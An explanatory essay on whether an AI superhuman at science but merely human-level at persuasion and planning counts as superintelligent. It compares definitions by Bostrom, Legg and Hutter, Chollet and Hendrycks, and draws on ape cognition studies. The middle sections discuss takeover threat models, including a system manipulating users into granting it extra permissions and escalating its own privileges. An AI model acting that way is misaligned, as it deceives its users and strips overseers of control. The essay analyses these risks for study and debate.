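# Is a superintelligence "smart" if it cannot out-persuade or out-plan individual humans?

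## The question and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, in most discussions an AI system, that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary that AI risk researchers still use. "Virtually all" allows some exceptions, and people disagree about how to describe a system that falls short in a domain as important to human affairs as persuasion.

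The test case for this disagreement is an imagined AI that is far better than any person at science and engineering, but no better than a skilled person at persuading or out-planning others. In an afternoon it designs a battery or an antibiotic that would have taken a good laboratory ten years. In a salary negotiation, an election campaign or a hostile takeover, it does about as well as an experienced professional. It is still capable with people, since skilled humans do win elections and run large companies. The description leaves a good deal open, including how many copies of the system run at once, how fast they run and what their owners let them access.

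### Three questions that sound like one

Asking whether the test case is "smart" can mean at least three things. One is the verbal question of whether "smart" or "superintelligent" is the right word for it. Two people can agree on everything the system does and still answer differently, because one reserves the word for scientific ability and the other for all-round effectiveness.

Whether such a lopsided system is likely to exist is a separate, empirical question. A machine need not have the human mix of talents. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on "cognitive superpowers", begins with the point that AI agents might have very different skill profiles. The chapter lists technology research, strategizing and social manipulation separately, alongside hacking, economic productivity and intelligence amplification (a system's ability to improve its own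 mind). But the lopsidedness might not last, because according to the same summary, a system with strong AI research skills might be able to build the social skills it lacked. AI research is itself a kind of engineering, so the system in the test case would presumably be very good at it.

The lopsidedness might instead come from a limit on persuasion itself, if no human or machine can persuade much better than the best people already do. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls the room for improvement above the best human performance at a task "headroom"; tic-tac-toe, for example, has none. Grace guesses that the domains that matter have a lot, though she calls the question open. The difference is important for anyone who takes comfort from the test case, because the system may learn to persuade better next year unless it is already at the limit of what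 persuasion can do.

Another question, a practical one, is whether the system would be dangerous. Grace breaks the usual argument for existential risk from AI (human extinction or something comparably final) into three claims: superhuman systems will pursue goals, those goals will be bad for people, and the systems will be able to take control of the future from humans. The dispute over the test case is about the third claim. Someone who expects the system to be harmless because it would have no goals of its own is making a different argument, and might be right however capable the system was.

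Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A person can refuse to call the test case superintelligent and still fear it, because a system that can design a new pathogen could do harm without winning a debate. Someone else can call it superintelligent and not fear it, because producing what it designs takes money, laboratories and people who agree to help.

In his 16 May blog post *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had basically defined intelligence as power. He then complained that people conflate AI that seeks power with AI that is superintelligent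 in science and technology.

Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI policy at the Trump White House, argues that even a misaligned system (one whose goals conflict with those of the people it should serve) with no safeguards to hinder it would fail to take over the world, because too many of the steps require capital or dealing with complex systems that are hard to predict. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, quotes his view that intelligence is "neither omniscience nor omnipotence". His critic answers that the system doesn't need to be omnipotent, only better than humans. Their disagreement doesn't depend on how either of them defines "superintelligence".

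### The argument from species

Much of the worry about superintelligence starts from a comparison with other animals. In three lines:

1. Humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. AI will be more intelligent than humans.
3. So AI will dominate humans.

In Bostrom's version, the fate of humans would come to depend on a machine superintelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page from the research group AI Impacts, collects other versions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell speaks of "the gorilla problem", and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith remarks that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

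The versions do not all name the same trait, and the differences matter for the test case. Bostrom writes of machines surpassing human brains in "general intelligence", and AI Impacts writes more broadly of cognitive abilities. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the breadth of a human mind), is more specific. He attributes human control of the world to the coordination of complex societies and the use of advanced technology, and he predicts that AIs will overtake humans at the types of tasks by which humans maintain and exert that control. The system in the test case clearly outdoes people at inventing technology, but, as described, it may not outdo them at coordination, much of which consists of persuading and planning. So it may fit line 2 under one wording but not under another. Even if it does fit, whether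 line 3 follows is a separate question.

### Capability, power and what lies between them

Patel had trouble with his definition because people use one word in everyday talk for both capability and power. Capability is how well a system performs a task when it is given the task and the means to do it. Power is the ability to change the world as one wishes, whether through skill, money, office, allies, tools or anything else. A bridge engineer may know better than anyone where a bridge should go and how to make it stand, but the transport minister, who has no engineering skill, decides whether it gets built.

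Capability is one of several sources of power. Grace also names money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination, and notes that AI systems are not guaranteed any of these.

Whether a capability turns into power often depends on affordances, meaning what others and the surroundings allow an agent to do, such as own property, hold office, give orders or use a network. The psychologist James Gibson coined the term in the 1960s for what an environment offers an animal. A skilled new bookkeeper, for example, cannot work on a company's accounts until someone gives her a password. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report on how people might lose control of AI systems and how to prepare for it, gives a similar example. A system capable of corresponding with people by email cannot do so until someone gives it access to the infrastructure for email. If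 someone also lets it create cloud accounts and manage credentials, it can allocate computing resources to itself or escalate its own privileges, without any change to the model.

Humans can therefore withhold affordances, but this is only partly reassuring for the test case. *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that advanced future systems might manipulate insufficiently informed users into granting additional affordances, much as the bookkeeper might talk a colleague into lending her a password. Persuasion gets so much attention in arguments about AI risk in large part because a system could use it to gain permissions.

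A system has a persuasive advantage if it changes people's beliefs or actions more than a skilled human can in the same setting. If two experienced fundraisers work the same street for the same charity, and one raises twice as much week after week, she has a persuasive advantage over the other. A television advertisement may raise more than either of them because it reaches more people, even if it moves each person less. Similarly, an AI that talks to ten million voters at once could swing an election without having a persuasive advantage.

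Strategic advantage means reaching goals against opponents, or under uncertainty, more reliably than a skilled human with the same resources. For example, when good poker players start with equal stacks of chips, one evening proves very little because luck decides so much of it. A player who is ahead of the same strong opponents after a thousand evenings is out-planning them. If one player started with ten times the chips, the comparison would no longer measure planning.

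The question assumes a system that can't out-persuade or out-plan individual humans. Outperforming individuals is also a fairly modest bar. *Superintelligence 8* explains that when Bostrom calls social manipulation or strategizing a "superpower", he means a level that substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. A system could out-argue every individual alive and still fall far below that level.

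### Three terms from statistics

Much of the evidence on human intelligence consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities go together. Height and shoe size have a fairly high positive correlation, meaning that taller people mostly wear larger shoes, with plenty of exceptions. At 1, the points on a graph would fall exactly on a rising straight line, at −1 they would fall on a descending one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9 percent of the variation. A correlation also does not identify a cause. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons.

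The standard deviation measures how spread out a group is, or roughly how far a typical member lies from the average. Calculating it means squaring each member's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. If the men in a town average 175 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7, and their heights follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them are between 168 and 182 centimetres tall, and about one in forty is taller than 189. Makers of IQ tests set the scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. A score of 130 is two standard deviations above the average, and about 2 percent of people score higher.

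IQ ranks people against other people. On a bell curve, only about one person in a billion scores 190 or higher, which is six standard deviations above the average. Hardly anyone alive scores above that, so a phrase like "an AI with an IQ of 1,000" has no meaning, because there is no population to compare the AI with.

The final term is the g factor, a statistical factor that summarises the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test, and psychologists often treat IQ scores as estimates of it. They know little about what causes the correlations between tests.

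The g factor summarises differences among the people who took a set of tests, on those tests, and typical IQ tests do not include tasks such as negotiating a salary. It is not a quantity that a machine could simply have more of. Machines' abilities do not have to follow the human pattern. A pocket calculator, for example, is better than anyone at arithmetic but cannot write a sentence. The g factor alone gives no reason to expect that an AI with superhuman ability in physics would also be superhuman at persuasion, and no reason to rule it out.

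### What each kind of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence bear on the test case, and each has a different weakness. A definition settles how a word is used, which can help two people see that they were talking past each other, but it isn't evidence of what a machine can do. Comparisons between species involve enormous differences in power, but only one species has come to dominate the planet, and it differed from its rivals in hands, speech and social life as well as in reasoning. Studies of individual people can use careful measurements of thousands of subjects, but they cover a narrow range of ability, and a relationship that is weak within a narrow range may be strong across a wide one. Among professional basketball players, for example, height may barely predict who scores most, even though it had a large effect on who became a professional. Firms and nations differ in power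 far more than individuals do, but they also differ in wealth, law and history, so the effect of intelligence is hard to isolate. Experiments on AI systems test the machines themselves, sometimes alongside skilled humans under equal conditions. But each experiment covers a single setting, such as a ten-minute conversation about a policy or a set of forecasts for the next few months, and the model may be out of date by the time the results appear.

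## What definitions of intelligence say about the test case

The system in the test case probably falls short of Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence, because persuading and planning are two large exceptions to "virtually all domains". The verdict depends partly on how someone divides up the domains. Two exceptions might be tolerable on a list of a hundred domains, most of them academic, but not on a list of five. Planning is also awkward to list as a domain, since a chemist plans a synthesis and a general plans a campaign, and the system is superhuman only at the chemist's kind of planning.

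Bostrom's early definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), is stricter than the one in his book. It requires an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, "including scientific creativity ...". The test case clearly fails on social skills, so the 1998 definition gives a firmer reason not to call it a superintelligence.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea of superintelligence to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. The test case fails that definition too. But Good went on to argue that such a machine could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion", and this argument requires only that the machine surpass humans at designing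 machines. The test case is superb at engineering, so it could meet that requirement without being ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

### Prediction and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence as two kinds of work, prediction and steering. Prediction means working out what you will observe before you observe it, and steering means finding actions that lead to an outcome you have chosen. An engineer predicts the load at which a beam will break, and steers by choosing a thicker beam. A negotiator predicts what the other side will accept, and steers by making the right offer at the right moment.

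The test case predicts and steers physical things far better than anyone, but it predicts and steers people only as well as a professional does. Yudkowsky and Soares would hardly call that superintelligence. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a web page that accompanies the book, they complain that English has no word for general mental competence that is free of the nerd-versus-jock stereotype. They write that Hollywood's idea of an intelligent character is someone who has memorised a lot of science facts. They use "intelligent" to describe a mind that does powerful cognitive work and tends to succeed at its objectives, whatever those are.

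The same page also defines a more precise idea, relative efficiency. Alice is "instrumentally efficient" relative to Bob in some domain if Bob can't predict any of the ways in which she is failing to reach her goals, though she may still make mistakes. The page's example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who loses to the chess program Stockfish but whose moves an ordinary player shouldn't expect to improve on. If one of Carlsen's moves looks bad to you, you look at the board again to see what you missed. "Epistemic efficiency" is the same idea applied to predictions, and economists take roughly this attitude to the price of a heavily traded share.

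By this definition, the answer for the test case depends on the domain. An engineer who thinks she has found a flaw in the system's turbine should suspect her own analysis first, but a good negotiator who thinks the system has just made a bad offer may well be right and can profit from it. Because efficiency compares two agents within one domain, nobody has to decide how smart the system is overall.

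### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter looked for a definition that would apply equally to a person, a dog and a chatbot. They condensed the common features of psychologists' definitions into one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and then expressed it mathematically.

In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two coins over and over, and the player guesses each time whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins fell, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess 1. If the coins are biased, an intelligent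 player notices after a while and changes the guess. The formula for universal intelligence adds up how well an agent does in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ (mu) is one environment, such as the coin game, a chess match or a wage negotiation.
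- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, averaged over all the ways the interaction might go.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the "reference machine".
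- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter could not count every environment equally because E is infinite, so they give simpler environments more weight. They justify this choice by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next, but a person who answered 58 would lose the mark on an intelligence test. Under Legg and Hutter's weighting, agents that, on average, prefer simple explanations score higher.

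Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it does very well in one environment with a small weight and badly nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward so far, because that program gets at least some reward in almost any environment. Unlike Deep Blue, the system in the test case should score well, because it is superhuman at all of science and engineering, which include an enormous variety of problems.

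Nobody can calculate whether it would score better than a person, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter aren't sure that humans would do well. Much of the brain specialises in processing information from human sense organs, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might already outscore us. The scale also has no threshold for superintelligence. The only agent they describe as "super intelligent" is AIXI, a theoretical perfect agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run.

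### An example in which the ranking flips

A toy example shows how the formula scores an agent with uneven abilities. Suppose there are only three environments, two technical and one social, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A person scores 0.6 in each. The AI scores 0.9 in both technical environments and 0.3 in the social one.

If the social environment is the most complex (K = 3), the totals are:

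- AI: 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.3 × 1/8 = 0.7125
- Person: 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 1/8 = 0.525

The AI wins comfortably. Now suppose the social environment is the simplest (K = 1) and the technical ones have complexities of 2 and 3:

- AI: 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.4875
- Person: 0.525, as before

The person now scores higher overall, although neither one's abilities have changed. With these scores, the AI scores lower overall whenever the social environment carries more than half of the weight.

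The example gives the AI a score of 0.3 in the social environment, much worse than the person's 0.6, but the test case requires only that the AI be no better than a skilled human. If the AI also scored 0.6, it would come out ahead under any weighting (0.75 against 0.525 in the first arrangement, 0.6375 against 0.525 in the second). So the ranking depends on the weights only if the AI is worse than people at something. That seems likely enough for a real machine, but it is an extra assumption.

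The first arrangement seems closer to what Legg and Hutter had in mind. A program that simulates a human opponent would presumably be very long, while many puzzles in mathematics and physics can be simulated in a few lines. Taken at face value, their weights favour the test case because they make dealing with people count for very little. Someone who thinks dealing with people is most of what intelligence is for will see this as a defect in the weights.

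### Who chooses the weights

Legg and Hutter hoped that Kolmogorov complexity would spare people from making such choices. It does so only in part, because the length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine. For any two machines, the values of K differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the program that lets one simulate the other. That difference is small enough for many purposes, but the weights are powers of two, so a two-bit difference changes a weight fourfold, as happened to the social environment in the example. Legg and Hutter admit that a different reference machine can change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

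*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be by studying different "priors", or complete sets of weights. One example uses AIXI, the agent with the maximum score under the original weights. It adds nearly all the weight to an environment where the first action AIXI would take leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. All other environments share the remaining weight. AIXI then scores close to 0, and any agent that starts differently scores close to 1.

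Leike and Hutter also proved the reverse. Any policy that a computer can carry out scores almost as high as possible under some set of weights. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. Even doing nothing can rank as almost the most intelligent policy. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

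That is perhaps too strong as a description of practice, since nobody would seriously propose these weights, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural. But nobody has found a natural machine either. They report that Markus Müller tried to derive a preferred machine from how easily machines simulate one another, but his calculation had no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that are easy to translate into some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. The test case raises the same problem without contrived environments. A physicist and a party whip would give social environments quite different weights, and nothing in the theory shows that either is mistaken.

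Leike and Hutter also prove that whenever one agent beats another in some computable environment, the second beats the first in a different one. So no agent that beats a person somewhere can be at least as good as that person in every computable environment. A claim that the test case is "at least as good at everything" therefore has to mean everything on a human list of tasks.

Some critics doubt that a measure of intelligence should average over all computable environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) accepts that a universal agent is in one sense unbeatable across all environments, but notes that you wouldn't want to be a passenger in a car it was driving. Google's self-driving system would do better because it starts with a good deal of knowledge about our planet. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence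 and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without the razor, Legg and Hutter lose their stated reason for preferring simple environments, and how to weight the environments is again an open question.

### Stalin and the starting position

Patel's own definition of intelligence was nearly the same as Legg and Hutter's informal one, and his objection applies to both. By that standard, he argues, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, because he got his way over a sixth of the world's land, in matters from steel production to music. Yet people who imagine a superintelligence don't imagine an improved Stalin. If the objection is right, the definition measures power, and the test case would score poorly until someone gave it power.

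A defender can reply that a fair comparison should put agents in the same starting position and average their results over many different situations, whereas Patel looks at one man's career after he had acquired a secret police. The formula meets both conditions. In each environment, every agent starts from the same point with the same available actions, and the reward signal gives them all the same goal, so an agent earns no credit for having wishes that are easy to satisfy.

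Chess players judge a gap in skill by how many pieces the stronger player can give up and still win. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Magnus Carlsen could start without a rook and still beat most people. A ruler who uses an army to defeat people who have none is like a player with extra pieces, so his victories reveal little about his skill.

Legg and Hutter also deal with luck. In one of their examples, a man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" You keep the note if you answer yes, and he keeps it if you answer no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible person is saying yes every time. But without your knowing it, he plans to shoot you if you say yes to the thirteenth. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence depends on choosing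 the actions most likely to succeed on the available evidence, even if they happen to fail. Luck of this kind also affects many of the outcomes in a single career, however spectacular.

The reply works against the objection as Patel put it. If Stalin had to start from scratch in a thousand different lives, such as a shipyard apprentice, a doctoral student in chemistry or a junior clerk in a ministry, he would probably do very well in the ministry. But it's hard to believe that he would come first in the chemistry department, let alone do best on average across all those lives.

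The reply is harder to apply to machines, because a fair start requires a line between the agent and its circumstances. For a person the line is fairly clear. Memory belongs to the person and a seat on the Politburo belongs to the circumstances, though a trustworthy face is harder to place. For an AI, someone has to decide whether running fast, or running as ten thousand copies, is part of its intelligence or part of its circumstances. Legg and Hutter think it superfluous or wrong to build limits on computing resources into the definition, and they would give full credit to an absurdly large look-up table if it performed well enough. By that standard, ten thousand copies that act together could count as one very intelligent agent. Their formula applies to any agent but doesn't determine where an agent ends, so Stalin together with his ministries could also count as one, if someone treats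 the whole apparatus as a single agent that reads reports and issues orders.

The averaging also needs weights, which again raises the problem of who chooses them. If most of the weight goes to environments in which people succeed by building alliances and frightening rivals, Stalin moves back towards the top of the ranking. Perhaps he should, because he was a cobbler's son who beat better-known revolutionaries to the leadership, and that must have taken great ability of some kind.

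Even where the reply works, its use is limited because equal starts are rare outside games. Patel remarks that games such as Diplomacy and Go, which isolate and reward strategic reasoning, have shaped people's intuitions about power, while real power comes more from having the authority and trust to get people to collaborate. An average over equal starts would show how the test case might do as a newcomer, but not what it could do from the position its owners give it.

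### Intelligence as efficient learning

AI researcher François Chollet thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure, because with enough training data or built-in knowledge, a system can become very good at a task without being able to learn a new one. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, the amount of experience it has had and how far it has to generalise. The idea has precedents in psychology, such as Woodrow's definition of intelligence as the "capacity to acquire capacity". Legg and Hutter include this in their collection of definitions and use it to ask whether a young child, who can do little yet learns fast, is as intelligent as an adult.

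Chollet's definition can't be applied to the test case as it stands, because the description covers what the system can do but not how it learned to do it. Suppose one AI reaches professional level in negotiation after a billion practice sessions and another after fifty conversations. They perform equally well, but Chollet would call the second much more intelligent. He would also rank a human negotiator who learned the job in a few years of meetings above the first AI. Similarly, if the system can design excellent batteries only because its makers trained it on every battery experiment ever performed, it might be less intelligent in this sense than a good graduate student.

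Legg and Hutter partly disagree with Chollet about this. Their measure gives fast learners a higher score, because an agent that learns early collects more reward. But they reject the idea that using fewer resources makes a mind more intelligent. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they write, we would not consider it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

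Chollet's definition is most useful for asking whether the system's abilities would stay uneven. If a system learns efficiently in general but has become only as persuasive as a skilled human, it may have had little practice with people, in which case more practice should help. Or it may have had plenty of practice, which would suggest that there is little room to be more persuasive than a skilled human.

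### Intelligence as a battery of tests

Psychologists have measured general intelligence in people for more than a century, but AI researchers have mostly ignored their work. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes this as somewhat surprising, since psychologists already had a definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does draw on psychology. It counts a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together.

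The list has ten domains, each worth 10 percent of the total, and a score of 100 percent means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues applied it to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition, usage | 6% | 10% |
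| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, induction, theory of mind, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling fluently and without invention | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | interpreting and producing images | 0% | 4% |
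| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The skills that the test case lacks count for little in "A Definition of AGI". Planning makes up 1 percent of the total score, and the sample question asks for a travel itinerary that fits three cities into fourteen days around the available flights. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, makes up 2 percent. Its sample question asks whether a shopper who has just picked up a can of crisps is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the tests of common sense and of recognising emotions in faces also cover interpersonal skills. But none of their ten domains tests persuading anyone, or planning against an opponent who is also planning. GPT-5 got full marks for both theory of mind and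 planning, but the questions are so easy that this is little evidence that it could out-persuade or out-plan a person.

The test case could score 100 percent and count as AGI with only ordinary social skills. It could also fail if, for instance, it could not remember yesterday's conversation, a point the description leaves open. Its brilliance in science would not help in either case, because the score in each domain is capped at the level of a highly proficient educated adult. An AI already at that level in mathematics would score no higher for proving theorems no human could prove. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the scale to find the point at which machines match people, and they adopt Bostrom's definition for superintelligence.

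Great strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another if the pass mark is 100 percent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several kinds of AGI definition, concludes that existing models fail this kind because it demands parity across the whole profile and their profiles are "jagged", very high in some areas and very low in others. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. Below the pass mark, though, the score is a plain sum, which they warn could mislead. An AI could score 90 percent overall with zero on long-term memory storage, and its inability to retain anything new would badly impair it. They admit that other weightings would be reasonable and recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total.

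Legg and Hutter raised a deeper worry about human tests in 2007. We can safely assume that a person who does well on an intelligence test is not a bundle of programs written to answer that sort of question, but we can't assume this about a computer. Hendrycks and colleagues try to address this by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so that evaluators can rephrase the questions or use new ones. That should catch a system that has memorised the answers, but it would not show that a system with the abilities on the list also has others, as a person might.

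### Is there a single scale?

These verdicts differ, and some philosophers and economists think this is because there is no single thing to measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept a definition close to Legg and Hutter's, the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they reject turning it into one number. They argue that there are very many possible goals and environments, and that any way of sorting and weighting them is arbitrary. Someone might build a model that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they write, but there will always be another model, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. The toy example with three environments shows this problem on a small scale.

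Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect that of AI to be "strange". They expect it to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to combine great insight with errors that few people would make. They reject the argument, often made by critics, that such errors prove a machine isn't intelligent. An image classifier, for example, may misidentify an object after a change to the picture that no human can see, but humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a failure to win an argument would not show that the test case was unintelligent, nor would a brilliant exam result show that it could run a campaign.

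On their view, people should expect to see something roughly like the test case, and "is it smarter than us overall?" has no good answer. They also predict that humans will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI systems have a different architecture from ours. That prediction doesn't follow from the absence of a single scale. A machine could have a strange mix of strengths and weaknesses and still be better than us at everything we care about, just as a decathlete with uneven abilities may still beat an office worker in all ten events.

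Robin Hanson, an economist who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI for many years, holds a similar view for different reasons. He sees intelligence as a large collection of partly general tools that minds and societies have accumulated over a long time. His 2011 blog post *The Betterness Explosion* makes the point with a parody. Many things have got better over history, so imagine someone warned that whoever discovered the theory of a general property called "betterness" could build a thing that made itself better and better until it took over the world. Few people would be frightened. "Better" summarizes countless separate improvements, and there is no reason to expect a grand theory of it. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" is the same kind of summary. He allows that a powerful theory of intelligence is possible, but thinks people should want clearer signs of one before they worry.

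If Hanson is right, the test case is unremarkable. It has excellent tools for engineering and ordinary ones for dealing with people, and there is no strong reason to think the engineering tools will soon produce better social ones. Someone would have to build or discover those, probably bit by bit.

Scott Alexander defended talk of general ability in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, a 2025 post on his blog *Astral Codex Ten*. He thinks intelligence only has to exist in the loose way that most useful concepts do, as a bundle of things that tend to go together, rather than as a single hidden substance. He compares it to strength. There are many muscles and many ways to test them, but it still makes sense to say that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother. The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's conclusion from the history of AI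 that general methods that use more computing power have tended to beat clever methods designed for one task. Developers who trained larger models on more data found that the models improved at many things at once, and Alexander thinks that people who expected this predicted AI better than people who expected a separate advance for each skill.

The evidence partly supports both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one by Ilić and Gignac and one by Ren and colleagues, which found that many abilities of AI systems correlate highly with the computing power used in their initial training, as Alexander would predict. In Hendrycks and colleagues' own table, GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains and lower in none, which also fits his view. But the other three scores did not change, and long-term memory storage stayed at zero while mathematics reached full marks.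 Some of the gains also look like Hanson's separate tools, since the version of GPT-4 they tested could not process images or sound, and later models gained those abilities because OpenAI set out to add them.

Comparisons of strength also work best in easy cases. Tyson beats the grandmother at almost every lift, so nobody needs to agree on how much each lift should count. Comparing a weightlifter with a rock climber is harder, and two coaches could disagree for good reasons. It is fair to call the system in the test case smarter than a skilled person if it equals that person at dealing with people and is far ahead in the laboratory, because that comparison is like the one between Tyson and the grandmother. If the system is noticeably worse with people, the comparison is more like the one between the weightlifter and the climber, and the answer depends on what someone wants the system to do.

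## Evidence from animals

According to the argument from species, humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent. How far this applies to the test case depends on which abilities gave humans that dominance. If it came mainly from skill with the physical world, such as working out causes and making tools, then a superintelligence like the one in the test case could come to dominate humans as humans dominate gorillas. The comparison is much weaker if humans dominate mainly because of their skill in dealing with one another.

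### One set of tests for three species

Human brains are about three times as large as those of the other great apes. One explanation for human abilities is that a bigger brain is better at everything, with more memory, faster learning and longer planning. Another is that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and that each child uses these skills to learn everything else. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested the two explanations by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school.

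In the physical tasks, the subjects had to do things like follow a hidden reward as its location changed, judge which of two quantities was larger, or pull in a reward with a stick. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution they had just watched, follow someone's gaze, or work out what a person was trying and failing to do. If bigger brains are better at everything, the children should have led by about as much on both kinds of task. These are the average shares of correct responses:

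| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Reading others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children and the chimpanzees tied overall on the physical tasks, but the chimpanzees did much better on some of them. About three quarters of the chimpanzees used a stick to fetch a reward, compared with fewer than a quarter of the children. On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape species. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the results do not support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence.

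About half of the children's social lead comes from the test of learning by watching, which had only three trials. Without it, the gap between children and chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20. Humans also designed and ran all the tests, which may have helped the children. Herrmann and colleagues note, though, that in earlier studies with the same social tasks it made no clear difference whether the apes dealt with a human or another ape. Most of the chimpanzees were much closer to maturity than the children, so a tie with two-and-a-half-year-olds doesn't mean that unschooled human adults would tie with chimpanzees.

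If Herrmann and colleagues are right, people develop social skill first and learn science much later. They think a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of the mental skills that set humans apart. A person with no social skill would therefore never become an engineer. A machine can learn science without social skill, because its developers can train it directly on what people have written down. The system in the test case already knows the science despite its modest social skill. But people also use social skill to get others to work with them, and the system might be unable to do that.

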